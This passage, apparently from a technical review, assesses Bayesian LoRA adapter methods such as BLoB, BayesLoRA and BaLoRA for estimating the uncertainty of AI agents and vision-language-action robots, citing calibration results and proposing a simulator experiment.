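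Like semantic entropy, the formula misses confident errors, so an agent that is certain of the wrong Portland would not ask for clarification. The proposal also does not show that agents complete more tasks when they use the formula to choose questions.

### Bayesian adapters and physical tasks

Developers can fine-tune a VLA with LoRA, so they could in principle apply BLoB or Laplace-LoRA to it. But KnowNo, VLAConf, and Zollo and Zemel's methods all estimate uncertainty with the model's weights fixed, so their results don't show how well a distribution over adapters would capture a VLA's uncertainty.

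BayesLoRA's developers have made the most direct claims about agents. In an early version from June 2025, they presented the method as a safeguard for agents but tested it only on sentiment classification with the small model DistilBERT and on five example sentences. The current paper, *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025), focuses on choosing the adapter's rank automatically. Each component of the adapter has its own noise level, and training removes the components whose noise outweighs their effect.

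The paper's experiments cover standard language-understanding tests and the same six multiple-choice datasets as most work on Bayesian adapters. With Llama-2-7B and ten samples, BayesLoRA reduced the ECE of ordinary LoRA from 29.8 to 20.6 percentage points on WinoGrande-Small, but raised it from 3.2 to 6.9 on BoolQ. A version with about as many parameters as BLoB had an ECE of 10.9 on OpenBookQA, compared with BLoB's 3.8. None of these tests involves a sequence of actions, a tool or a decision to ask for help.

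The noise in BayesLoRA is another reason for caution because each weight's standard deviation is proportional to the weight's size, so a weight that training leaves at zero gets no noise. A robot may depend on such weights when it meets an object that wasn't in its demonstrations.

*BaLoRA* (2026) also expresses the hope that methods of its kind will spread to safety-critical applications. Its evidence includes state-of-the-art accuracy on most of its common-sense reasoning tasks with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on such tasks is little evidence of whether a robot's confidence would fall before it made an error.

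A test on physical tasks would also have to account for uncertainty that lasts from one step to the next. Suppose two adapters are equally plausible. One gets every step right, and the other gets each step right 80% of the time. Over ten steps, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds 11% of the time, for an average of 55%. Averaging the two adapters at each step instead gives a success rate of 90% per step, or only 35% over ten steps. The software therefore has to follow each adapter through the whole task, which is possible in a simulator but not in a single run on a real robot.

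A useful first experiment would train a VLA with BLoB and compare its confidence estimates with those from a prompt ensemble and VLAConf in the same simulator, reporting both AUROC and ECE. Drawing ten adapter samples would take about as long as running the prompt ensemble. The researchers could then add objects to the scene that appeared in no demonstration, without recalibrating.
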